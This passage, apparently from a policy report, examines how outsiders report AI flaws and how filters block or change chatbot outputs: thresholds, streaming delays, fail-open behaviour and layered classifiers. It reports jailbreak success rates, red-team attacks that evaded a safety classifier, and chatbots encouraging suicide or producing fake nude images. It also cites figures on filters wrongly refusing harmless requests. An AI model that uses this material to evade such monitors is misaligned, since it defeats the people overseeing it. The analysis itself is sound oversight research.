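The existing systems were much more awkward to use. Their forms had from seven to 53 fields, only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, and many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Only two forms asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, which a company needs to know if it faces a deadline.

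FLARE-AI makes reports easier to send, but it can't make a company act on them. Deadlines may also work less well for AI than for ordinary software. A programmer can often fix a faulty line of code in a day, but a model trained to refuse one dangerous request may still comply when the request is worded slightly differently. If the flaw is still there at the deadline, the auditor has to either publish it while people can still exploit it or wait, which shows the company that the auditor's deadlines mean little.

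### Whether AI developers fix what outsiders report

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the flaw reports they receive, so outsiders currently cannot calculate how often or how fast developers fix reported flaws. The known cases are mixed. Developers fixed problems that government testers found before release, while X's restrictions on Grok's image editing left gaps. But these are cases that someone chose to publicize, and outsiders cannot tell whether developers fixed or ignored reported flaws that were never made public.

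Companies' policies show which reports they are prepared to receive. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) studied 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting security flaws and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Of the policies that addressed AI flaws, 90% accepted reports of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it. The share was 45% for harmful output, 27% for jailbreaks and 17% for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact).

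So companies mostly welcome reports of flaws that threaten their own property or their customers' data. They are less keen to hear that a chatbot gives bad advice, the kind of flaw most public incidents involve. A company whose policy excludes jailbreaks may still handle them through another channel, or may only be declining to pay for them because they are so common. But a researcher who reports the painkiller advice to a security team may well be told it is out of scope.

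Piao and colleagues also describe earlier research in which someone reported a hidden-character attack to several companies that sold language software. Most of them didn't fix the problem at the time. The case is too old to be strong evidence about today's developers.

### Trusted flaggers

Under Article 22 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, national regulators can grant trusted flagger status to an organization with expertise in a particular kind of illegal content. According to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, the organization must also be independent of online platforms and work accurately and objectively. Platforms must prioritize its notices and decide on them without undue delay, but they alone make the decision. A regulator can withdraw the status from a flagger whose notices are inaccurate.

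By November 6, 2026, regulators in 22 EU member states had approved 90 trusted flaggers, including child protection hotlines, fact-checkers and private anti-piracy firms (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules*). Trusted flaggers must publish yearly reports, so the figures on them are far better than those on people who report flaws to AI developers.

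The French helpline e-Enfance handles bullying, sexual blackmail and similar abuse of young people. Its results for 2025 varied enormously between platforms, as e-Enfance's *Transparency Report 2025* (2026) shows:

| Platform | Notices | Removals | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 1,021 | 845 | 83% |
| Instagram | 326 | 181 | 56% |
| Snapchat | 227 | 97 | 43% |
| YouTube | 52 | 18 | 35% |
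| X | 65 | 15 | 23% |

X answered every notice and left most of the content online. It may have been right in some cases, since a platform and a flagger can reasonably disagree about what is illegal. The sample is also small, at 65 notices. Still, the figures show that a duty to consider a complaint guarantees little about the result.

For HateAid, a German organization that supports victims of online abuse, unanswered notices were a much bigger obstacle to removal than refusals. HateAid's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026) covers 420 items that the organization reported between June and December 2025, of which platforms removed about 65%. When platforms announced a decision, they removed the content 91% of the time, but they never replied to a quarter of the notices.

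The removal rate also depends on the type of content. The French hotline Point de Contact sent 29,640 notifications in 2025, and 97% of the content was removed, according to Better Internet for Kids. The rate was 99.88% for child protection. For intimate images shared without consent, it was 64%, according to INHOPE's *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026). One likely reason is that a moderator can often recognize an image of child abuse on sight, but can't tell from a picture whether the adult in it agreed to its publication.

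Trusted flagger status adds work without providing funding. For *There is literally zero funding*, Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed seven trusted flaggers, one of which had spent more than 200 hours on its application. Their workload had grown while their resources stayed the same. Platforms' reporting forms make the job harder. HateAid found that TikTok allowed 400 characters to explain why something was illegal, and that YouTube's form for trusted flaggers accepted reports about videos and channels but not comments.

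Article 22 would be of limited use to a chatbot auditor. It covers illegal content, and bad medical advice is often legal. It also binds only online platforms, so it doesn't help with most private conversations. More than half of e-Enfance's 4,150 removal requests concerned private messaging services and fell outside Article 22. A trusted flagger could ask X to take down a fake nude image that Grok had posted, but that would not stop Grok from making another.

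### Keeping flags separate from orders

A flag leaves the decision with the platform only if the platform feels free to refuse. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, seek trusted flagger status to report content from people-smugglers. The proposal would also let Frontex ask national authorities to order a platform to remove content or hand over information about a user. In a letter quoted by Jahangir, 28 rights organizations warned that platforms would treat the agency's notices as "proxy takedown orders".

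The Commission's own draft guidelines, published in May, recommend that authorities with the power to issue orders should not also be trusted flaggers. In one example, a regulator rejects an authority's application because platforms couldn't tell whether it was writing to them as a flagger or as an authority that can issue orders. Frontex would only request orders, not issue them, so the proposal may comply with the letter of the guidelines, which aren't binding. But a platform that receives a notice from Frontex would know that the agency could request an order next.

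If an AI auditor can flag a chatbot's answer and ask a regulator to suspend the chatbot the next day, a cautious company will probably remove the answer without checking whether the auditor was right. This makes the flag more effective, but nobody has really reviewed it.

### Refusing to endorse

Financial auditors can't change the figures in a company's accounts, but they can formally refuse to approve them. They can approve the accounts, approve them with exceptions, declare them unreliable, or state that they couldn't get enough evidence to form an opinion. A bad opinion makes it harder or more expensive for the company to raise money and can contribute to its bankruptcy. Knowing this may tempt auditors to be lenient.

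AI auditing has the beginnings of such a system. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report resembled an approval with exceptions, since METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low but not the company's reasoning about the warning signs. Refusing to accept a specific claim is more useful than expressing general concern, because readers can see which claim failed. The auditor's contract must let it announce the refusal, because otherwise readers may never learn that the company asked for its approval.

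The value of an endorsement depends on how often the auditor refuses. Suppose an auditor endorses 90% of safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones. Its endorsement multiplies the odds that a system is safe by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. A refusal doubles the odds that the system is unsafe, because the auditor refuses 20% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. Companies would prefer the lenient auditor, and customers who didn't know its record would have no reason to object.

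A company can also avoid the question by not asking for an endorsement. No buyer currently expects a pharmacy chatbot to have one, so a refusal would do the pharmacy little harm unless the press reported it.

### A chatbot that encourages suicide

Limiting outside observers to reporting what they find works well for most faults, which can wait a few days. That limit is harder to justify when a monitor reads a donated conversation and sees a chatbot encouraging the user to kill herself that night. A flaw report with a 90-day deadline or a published study would come too late to help her.

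Much depends on when the monitor reads the conversation. If the user exported her chat history weeks later, the emergency in the transcript has passed. But some donors install a tool that records new conversations, and a monitor could read one within the hour. Suppose it does, and it can contact her.

The best person to warn first is usually the user. She has agreed to take part in the study, and a human can send her the number of a crisis line without revealing anything about her to anyone else. If she doesn't reply and the danger seems immediate, the monitor can call the emergency services. They can reach her in person, but an unexpected visit from the police can be frightening and sometimes dangerous. The monitor should also tell the company about the fault at once, because the company may be able to interrupt the conversation. Telling relatives is riskier, since the monitor doesn't know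 whether one of them is part of the problem.

Whether the monitor has a legal duty to do any of this depends on the country. American law generally doesn't require people to rescue strangers. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. But the ruling rested on the relationship between therapist and patient, and a researcher has no such relationship with a donor, unless perhaps the study led the donor to believe that someone would step in. France and Germany make it a crime not to help someone in grave danger when one could do so safely. It is unclear how a court would apply those laws to someone reading a transcript.

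The moral argument for a duty is simpler. In the philosopher Peter Singer's well-known example, a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it ruins his clothes. Someone who took another road did nothing wrong, because he didn't know about the child. On this view, looking gives monitors the knowledge that makes an ordinary obligation apply, rather than creating a special one. The donor may also be relying on them, since someone who knows that researchers read her chats might assume they would act in an emergency.

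One objection is that monitors will often be wrong. A program might screen a million conversations, of which 100 involve a real and immediate danger. If it catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will produce about 10,000 false alarms, or 111 for every real case it catches. Many would be short stories, song lyrics or memories of an earlier crisis. A person would have to read every flagged conversation before anyone called the police, and most auditors don't employ people with the training to judge them. Donors might also stop sharing their most troubling conversations, the ones auditors most need to see.

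Another objection is that a duty would discourage auditors from looking. If only those who read a conversation have to act on it, an auditor can escape the duty by waiting a month before reading anything or by deleting every donor's contact details. Fewer people would then notice that the chatbot encourages suicide. One answer is to give the duty to any auditor that collects live conversations, whether or not anyone reads them promptly. An auditor could then no longer escape the duty by leaving them unread, though it could still choose to study only old conversations.

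On balance, someone who reads a conversation in time to help, believes the danger is real and can easily reach the user should warn her. The case for warning is much weaker when a program processes anonymous text, because nobody knows about the danger or could find the user. Auditors can settle most of this before they collect anything. They can tell donors whether anyone will read their conversations in time to help, store contact details separately from the transcripts, and arrange for a clinician to be on call.

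A warning to the user is still a report, even though it goes to her rather than to the company or the public, and it gives the monitor no control over the chatbot. It may save her life, but it won't protect the next person who has a similar conversation unless that person is also in the study or the developer fixes the fault.

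## How blocking and changing live outputs works

Protecting everyone who asks a chatbot the same dangerous question requires blocking or changing the answer before they read it. A tool can do this at four places between the model and the user. Its position determines whose cooperation it needs and what data it can access.

### Where a tool can act

| Place | Whose cooperation it needs | What it sees | Whom it affects |
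|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the developer's service | The developer | Prompts, replies, account history and possibly activations | Everyone who uses the model through that service |
| At the deployer's connection to the model | The deployer | Prompts, replies, the system prompt and the deployer's own records | That deployer's customers |
| On the user's device | The user, or whoever manages the device | Mostly what appears on the screen | That user |
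| On the network | The network's owner, plus control of the device if the tool is to read encrypted text | Otherwise only which service the user contacts, when, and how much data passes | Everyone on the network |

A deployer can use activations too if it runs a downloadable model on its own machines.

The pharmacy's software receives each reply before the customer does, so the pharmacy can send it through another company's filter first. The developer doesn't have to take part, although its contract may limit whom the pharmacy shares data with. The filter can also catch mistakes that the pharmacy caused, such as a wrong dose copied from an old leaflet. It doesn't protect customers of other businesses that use the same model.

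Browser extensions work well on computers, but phones generally prevent one app from altering another. Someone else may control even a filter that runs on the user's own machine. Microsoft offers such a filter for models that run locally on Windows, but each app's developer sets how strict it is.

A network operator that can't read the traffic can only cut off the whole service, as Indonesia and Malaysia did with Grok. An employer that manages its staff's computers can set them up to let it decrypt the traffic and so block individual answers.

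### One decision, step by step

Suppose the pharmacy's customer asks whether she can double her dose, and the model's reply is "Yes, that's fine." A filter on the pharmacy's servers might handle it like this:

1. The filter collects the text. The reply looks harmless by itself, so the filter needs the question as well. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic replaced separate filters for prompts and replies with one that reads the whole exchange.
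2. A classifier, a program trained on labeled examples, gives the exchange a score between 0 (harmless) and 1 (dangerous). This one gets 0.6.
3. The filter compares the score with thresholds that the pharmacy has chosen, say 0.3 and 0.8.
4. Below 0.3, it releases the reply. Above 0.8, it replaces the reply with a warning to speak to a pharmacist. In between, it holds the reply while a slower and more accurate check runs. If that check is also unsure, the filter refers the exchange to a pharmacist.

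Many products use coarser scales. Microsoft rates text as safe, low, medium or high in each of four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the filter acts at medium severity in all four by default. None of these categories covers an accidental mistake about a dose. An optional check that compares a reply with its source documents could catch some of these mistakes, but it wouldn't help if the leaflet itself was wrong.

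People who approve requests all day stop reading them carefully, so referring a decision to a person may not be the safest choice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Partway through each session, the testers saw a request for permission to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

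Anthropic was promoting the classifier, and the testers had little at stake because they weren't working on their own projects. A pharmacist who sees five doubtful replies a day would probably do much better than they did. But the result is still a good reason to send people only the few cases that a program can't decide.

### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold blocks more harmful replies, but also more harmless ones. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which the classifier can't determine.

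In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic is unusually open about this choice. Claude Fable 5, which it released that June, is good enough at finding software flaws to attract criminals, so Anthropic set its classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably benign. It called these extra blocked requests a "safety margin" and made the margin much larger than for any earlier model. Later that month, it added a classifier to close a gap that Amazon's researchers had found, and accepted that this would interrupt more routine programming.

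Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce both. Fable 5 also launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define which biology content is off limits and retrained the classifier on them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related interventions by about 85% in testing. The company checked that the new version still "generally" caught dangerous requests but didn't report how many the classifier missed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from better accuracy and how much from being more permissive.

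### Delay or partial release

Chatbots usually send text to the user while the model is still generating the rest, which is called streaming. A filter on streamed text must either hold the text back while checking it or let the user read it unchecked.

*Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, from Amazon's cloud company AWS, describes two modes that customers can choose between. In the default mode, the service holds each piece of a reply until the filter has scanned it. In the other mode, it sends each piece immediately, scans in the background and blocks everything after the first piece it finds inappropriate. The second mode adds no delay, but users may read harmful text before the filter catches it.

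Stopping a reply halfway can even make it worse. Suppose the chatbot's answer is "You can take two more tablets now, unless you have already had eight today." If the filter cuts the reply off at the comma, the customer gets the permission without the warning.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the delay from three ways of checking a reply. The average test reply had 160 tokens in 16 sentence-like chunks, and each classifier check took 36 milliseconds.

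- One check at the end adds 36 milliseconds. But if the service holds the reply until then and the model generates 40 tokens a second, the user looks at a blank screen for four seconds.
- Pausing the model for a check after every chunk adds 576 milliseconds in total. The user sees the first chunk after about 0.3 seconds.
- Checking each chunk while the model generates the next one adds only 36 milliseconds. The user reads about one chunk behind the model, and every chunk has passed a check before it appears.

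The last method works as long as checking a chunk takes less time than generating one. At 320 tokens a second, the model generates chunks slightly faster than the classifier can check them, and the delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds, which few people would notice.

These figures come from a simulation. A filter run by an outside company would also have to receive each chunk over the internet and send back a decision. If that raised the time per check to 150 milliseconds, the filter would still keep up with a model generating 40 tokens a second, because the model needs 250 milliseconds to generate each ten-token chunk. So delay alone is a weak reason to keep filters on the developer's own servers.

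The harder problem is that the start of a reply often doesn't show whether the rest will be unsafe. Yu and colleagues' classifier flagged 55% of the unsafe replies in their own test set by the first sentence and 90% by the second. In about a third of the unsafe replies, the service would therefore have released the first sentence before the filter stopped the second. That first sentence may have been harmless, so releasing it isn't always a failure.

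Checking after every token allows the earliest possible intervention, but single words are easy to misread. Anthropic's newest filter, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, checks continuously but averages the scores of neighboring tokens so that one odd word can't stop a reply.

### When the monitor fails

Every filter will sometimes crash or run too slowly. The designer has to decide beforehand whether replies should then pass unchecked ("fail open") or stop ("fail closed").

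Microsoft's cloud filter fails open. If it is down or can't finish in time, the request "still completes without content filtering", and the response includes an error message indicating this. The pharmacy can program its chatbot to check for that message and withhold the reply, so that the system fails closed. A pharmacy that hasn't read the documentation will unknowingly show customers unfiltered replies when the filter fails.

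Whether the filter should fail open or closed depends on the product. Suppose the chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day, one of them dangerous, and the filter is down for an hour. If it fails open, about 417 answers go out unchecked, with roughly a 4% chance that the dangerous one is among them. If it fails closed, about 417 customers get no answer. They can phone the pharmacy instead, so failing closed seems reasonable here, but it would be a poor choice for a system that relays emergency calls.

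A deployer can also prepare something in between, such as a simple backup filter or a fixed message with the pharmacist's number. If an outside body runs the filter, the contract should state what happens when it fails. Otherwise a fault at the auditor's office could shut down the company's product or silently remove its protection.

### Answers, actions, users and models

Blocking affects a single answer. When Microsoft's filter rejects a prompt, the deployer's software receives an error. When the filter stops a streamed reply, the user keeps the text that has already arrived, and the software receives a marker indicating that the filter cut off the rest. The deployer decides how to explain the block to the user.

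Rewriting an output is harder than blocking it because the tool has to produce something better. The simplest kind of rewriting masks a detail such as a phone number. Masking requires holding the text back, and AWS doesn't support it in the mode that sends text immediately. A more ambitious tool, like the guard in *PLLuM*, has a failed reply corrected and then checks the new version, which matters because a correction can introduce a new mistake.

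Anthropic usually replaces the whole answer. When a check on Fable 5 flags a request about biology, a less capable model answers instead, and the user can see that this has happened. Some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, get no answer (Anthropic). At launch, businesses that used Fable 5 through their own software had to configure the replacement themselves, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. A developer's safeguard can therefore work differently from one deployer to the next.

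Stopping an agent's action is easier in one respect. An agent sends a complete command, such as an instruction to delete a folder, so the filter can read all of it before anything happens. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how this works:

1. Low-risk actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the user's project, go ahead without a check.
2. A fast classifier screens everything else and leans toward blocking.
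3. If it objects, a slower check works through the same information step by step and makes the final decision.
4. If the slower check also objects, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the job.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system hands the decision to a person. If nobody is there, it ends the run.

An agent whose output is blocked by mistake usually needs only one more attempt, whereas a person whose question gets no answer may give up. Stopping an agent partway through a task is also risky, because it may, for example, have moved only half the files.

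Restricting a user affects everything that person does with the service, including harmless requests. Microsoft emails customers when it has confirmed abuse and usually lets them explain or fix the problem before it suspends them. The customer is often a business, so if Microsoft suspended the pharmacy, every patient would lose the chatbot. Companies can also use what they know about an account to adjust their filters. Anthropic mentions "account trust signals" as one way to reduce wrong blocks on its Opus 5 models. A browser filter without account records couldn't use this method.

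Blocking some users also requires knowing who they are. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Changing the model reaches the most people and takes the longest, because the developer has to train it further, test it again and release the new version to everyone. This can fix a fault at its source, so that no filter has to catch it, but it may also change unrelated answers. A tool at the pharmacy, on a phone or on the network can't change the model.

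### The developer's menu in 2023

Developers have known about most of these options for years. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a company could do if a model turned out to be dangerous after release. Much of its approach comes from cybersecurity, where teams plan for break-ins in advance.

| Type of correction | Examples | Who notices |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting users | Banning a person or group; keeping access only for approved users | Those who lose access |
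| Limiting frequency | Capping prompts per hour, or the number of apps built on the model | Heavy users first |
| Limiting features | Filtering outputs; shortening how much text the model can handle; switching off fine-tuning | People who use that feature |
| Limiting uses | Prohibiting high-stakes applications; cutting the model off from web browsing and other tools | Certain industries and agents |
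| Shutting down | Withdrawing the model; cutting its power; deleting it | Everyone |

A company can combine these measures. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, people use a model's agents to destabilize a small country's government. The developer caps the number of prompts per hour for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. Exempting these customers keeps the cap from causing harm itself.

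O'Brien and colleagues suggested automatic triggers for failures that spread too fast for people to meet and decide what to do, and manual triggers for cases that need thought or that the automatic system misses. They also urged developers to write these powers into their contracts, because businesses that have built products on a model will object when part of it is removed. Their two real examples of shutdowns were easier because Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses could come to depend on either.

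The paper's menu assumes that the developer controls access to the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, most of these restrictions are unenforceable. The menu is also intended for developers, and whether outsiders should have any of these tools is a separate question.

### A billion answers a day

False alarms outnumber real cases when a filter blocks rare harms. Suppose a service gives a billion answers a day and 10,000 of them are seriously harmful. If a filter catches 95% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, it blocks 9,500 harmful answers and about five million harmless ones, so only about 0.2% of its blocks are correct.

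In this example, a second check looks only at what the first one flagged. It keeps 95% of the true cases and 1% of the false ones.

| | One check | Two checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers blocked | 9,500 | 9,025 |
| Harmful answers missed | 500 | 975 |
| Harmless answers blocked | about 5,000,000 | about 50,000 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 0.2% | 15% |

The second check removes 99% of the wrong blocks but nearly doubles the number of harmful answers that get through. That is clearly a good trade for insults, but it may not be for instructions that could kill thousands of people.

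Most blocks are still wrong after two checks, but most users would rarely see a wrong one. A person who asks ten questions a day would get a wrong block about every 20 days with one check, and about once in five and a half years with two. In practice, wrong blocks would be spread less evenly. A nurse who asks about overdoses every day might get dozens while most people get none.

The second check also makes human review possible. If each case takes a reviewer one minute, reviewing the flags from a single check would take more than 10,000 people working eight-hour days, while reviewing those left after two checks would take about 120.

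This assumes that the two checks make independent errors, meaning that the second check is no more likely to flag a harmless answer that the first wrongly flagged than any other harmless answer. Real checks often share weaknesses. For example, both might flag a crime novelist's poisoning scene as dangerous. If the second check kept 20% of the first's false alarms instead of 1%, about a million harmless answers would stay blocked and fewer than 1% of blocks would be correct.

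Anthropic's figures for Claude Code give an idea of what a real second check achieves. The fast classifier wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000, and the slower check cut this to 0.4%, keeping about 4.7% of the false alarms. The share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, so the slower check kept about 89% of the correct blocks. With a second check of that quality, about 3.5% of the blocks in the billion-answer example would be right, rather than 15%. The comparison is rough, because these were programming commands and the sample of real dangerous actions contained only 52. With a sample that small, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

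Two checks tend to share fewer errors when they work differently. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe, a simple formula that turns the model's activations into a score, with classifiers that read the text. On attempts to get around the safeguards, the probe and a text classifier agreed less than two text classifiers did, and combining them caught more. This evidence is about harmful requests, so it doesn't show how much their false alarms overlap.

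### Published error rates and costs

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for filters on a large commercial service. Its first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, is named after its constitution, a written list of rules that the company uses to generate training examples. The filters screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would not catch the pharmacy's wrong dose.

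*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system cut the success rate of attempts to get around the safeguards from 86% to 4.4% in testing. That is a reduction of about 95%, which matches the catch rate assumed for the first check above.

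The 2026 successor uses a probe to screen everything and sends suspicious exchanges to a text classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compared it with three other designs:

| Design | Computing cost, compared with the older design | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate filters for prompts and replies | 100% | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
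| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier (the new system) | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Running the probe first saves a lot of computing. The probe adds almost none because it uses activations the model has already calculated, and only about 5.5% of traffic goes on to the text classifier. Anthropic puts the total at roughly 1% of the computing needed to run the model.

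The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic describes the new rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the table gives 0.073% for the older design, which would make the drop about a third. The 0.38% was also an increase of only about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, so chance could have changed it considerably.

Anthropic's summary describes 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. This means at most 0.05% of queries were wrongly refused, though nobody outside the company can tell how many of the refusals were right. The figure comes from a month of real traffic in December 2025, when the system ran in shadow mode. At a billion answers a day, 0.05% would be 500,000 refusals.

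The new system's miss rate is harder to state. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over roughly 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness. But a weakness counted as serious only if the same approach worked on more than five of eight dangerous questions, so the chance that a harmful answer gets through is not one in 198,000.

Filters that cover more kinds of harm seem to make more mistakes. Yu and colleagues' classifier covers eight categories. It caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences, averaged over five test sets, and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. At that rate, a service that gives a billion answers a day would interrupt about 74 million harmless ones. The rate on ordinary traffic is probably much lower, because these test sets contain many replies to provocative questions and few replies about everyday tasks such as recipes or spreadsheets.

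Results from different papers are also hard to compare. Many papers report an F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are right and has a maximum of 100. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) gives Meta's filter LlamaGuard3-8B a score of 45.2 on what appears to be the Safe-RLHF test set, while Yu and colleagues give it 88.7 on Safe-RLHF. The two papers' scores for the filter on another test set, BeaverTails, are nearly the same, at 67.9 and 67.7. The Safe-RLHF scores may differ because the papers used different samples or labels, and a buyer who read only one of the papers could badly misjudge the filter.

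Independent tests on private data are more informative. Apollo Research attacked Claude Code's classifier for two weeks and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had worked. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks it had kept secret. On the secret set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% (Anthropic).

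## Arguments for and against letting outside monitors block or change outputs

Developers and deployers can run all of these filters themselves. It takes a longer argument to give an independent monitor the same power, to use even when the developer objects:

1. Some harms happen too fast for a report to prevent.
2. Developers have commercial reasons not to stop them.
3. An outsider would judge the outputs more impartially.
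4. Someone can legitimately hold the power to intervene and answer for its errors.

The argument for letting outside monitors block or change outputs depends on four claims: reports arrive too late, developers don't reliably block what they should, the monitor is fair-minded, and the monitor has a right to intervene. If reports arrived in time, blocking would be unnecessary, and if developers were reliable, the monitor could leave blocking to them. Even a fair-minded outsider needs a right to intervene before editing other people's conversations.

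### Harms too fast for a report

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight. Control prevents a failure before or while it happens. Oversight mostly finds failures afterwards, then corrects them or discourages future ones. Oversight is enough when someone can easily undo the damage, as when a bank spots a fraudulent payment in time to reverse it. It is not enough when the damage is permanent, as with a fatal overdose.

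Blocking therefore makes most sense for outputs that do quick, hard-to-undo damage and that a filter can recognize at the time. The answers in this table are rough judgments.

| Output | Time until harm | Can anyone undo it? | Can a filter recognize it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement to commit suicide tonight | Minutes to hours | No | Often, if it reads the whole conversation |
| Advice to double a painkiller dose | Hours | Sometimes, with prompt treatment | Only if it knows the drug and the usual dose |
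| An agent's command to delete a company's files | Seconds | Only from a backup | Usually |
| A fake nude image posted in public | Minutes | Partly, because copies spread | It can recognize nudity but not consent |
| Instructions for making a nerve agent | Weeks or months | No, once someone has read them | Often |
| Program code with a subtle security flaw | Days to years | Usually, if someone finds it before an attacker does | Often not |
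| Loan advice that is worse for women | Months | Often, with compensation | Not from a single reply |
| A slanted account of a tax plan | Weeks or longer | Partly, with a correction | Rarely in a way that everyone accepts |

Blocking is much better than reporting for the nerve agent instructions, even though the harm itself is slow, because they can't be withheld once someone has read them. An auditor's report works better for the loan advice, because the discrimination shows only when many replies are compared, and a filter that checks one reply at a time would miss it. With program code, Manheim and Homewood doubt that watching in real time achieves much, since even the people who maintain a complex system often don't understand what a change will do.

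For the outputs that do qualify, delay allows more harm. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives one dangerous answer about painkillers a day, and the pharmacy takes 30 days to act on a report. Thirty customers get bad advice in the meantime. Manheim and Homewood suggest measuring what a safeguard achieves by multiplying its coverage, detection and remediation rates. If an outside filter sees 80% of the conversations, catches 90% of the dangerous answers in them, and stops 95% of those before the customer reads them, it prevents about 68% of the harm, or roughly 20 of the 30 answers.

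No person can read each reply in the fraction of a second before it appears, so an outside monitor would have to use a program that applies rules written in advance. That supports letting the monitor enforce a narrow rule about a known danger, such as painkiller doses above the legal maximum, but not giving it general permission to intervene whenever it dislikes an answer. The developer could also run the same narrow rule just as fast.

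### Developers' reasons to let harm continue

A developer that blocks too many outputs annoys its own customers, but the harm from blocking too few often falls on other people, such as those depicted in Grok's fake nude images.

A little algebra shows how much this can matter. Let p be the chance that a reply is harmful, H the damage it does if it is, and c the cost of blocking a harmless reply. Blocking is worthwhile when the expected damage is larger than the expected cost of a wrong block:

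pH > (1 − p)c, or p > c/(c + H)

If a harmful reply is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong block, the filter should stop any reply with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Suppose, however, that the developer bears all the losses from wrong blocks but only 1% of the damage from harmful replies. For the developer, a harmful reply is then only ten times as bad as a wrong block, so the threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9%. Even without malice, the developer would release a reply with a 5% chance of doing serious harm.

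Commercial pressure can also make a company more careful. A scandal like Grok's is presumably bad for business, and Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5. Governments could strengthen this pressure with fines and liability, which make the developer pay for more of the damage without giving anyone else control of its product.

Liability would be the simplest remedy if every harm came to light, but it only works for harms that somebody detects and traces to the company. Manheim and Homewood warn that firms have incentives to hide failures, or at least not to look hard for them.

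The developer's best argument against letting outsiders block outputs is that it knows the system and they don't. For example, an outside filter might stop every reply containing "take eight tablets" because eight tablets of a common painkiller at once would be an overdose. That filter would also block correct instructions for the steroid prednisolone, since eight 5-milligram tablets is an ordinary daily dose for an adult having an asthma attack.

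Changing outputs can also have effects that an outsider doesn't foresee. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. An update that makes the first system more accurate may make the unchanged second system work worse, because its makers tested it with the old estimates. An outside monitor that adjusted the first system's outputs could cause the same problem without knowing that the second system existed.

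The developer's better knowledge is a good reason for it to build and operate the filter, but a much weaker reason for it to decide how much risk other people should bear. An outsider could set the limit on risk and check the results while the developer did the blocking. The developer's advantage also shrinks when the outsider can get the facts it lacks, such as the pharmacy's list of drugs and doses.

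### Whether an outsider would be fairer

An outside monitor has its own incentives. If newspapers blame it for every dangerous reply it misses and hardly anyone notices its wrong blocks, it will tend to block too much, the opposite of the developer's bias. With the same numbers as before, a monitor that takes all the blame for the damage but bears only 1% of the losses from wrong blocks would stop any reply with more than a 0.001% chance of being harmful, and most of the replies it stopped would be safe.

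A second problem arises if the monitor is also the system's auditor, and accountants have dealt with it for decades. The international ethics code for accountants describes a "self-review threat", the danger that accountants won't properly evaluate their own firm's earlier work. The US government's auditing standards add a "management participation threat", which arises when auditors take on management's job.

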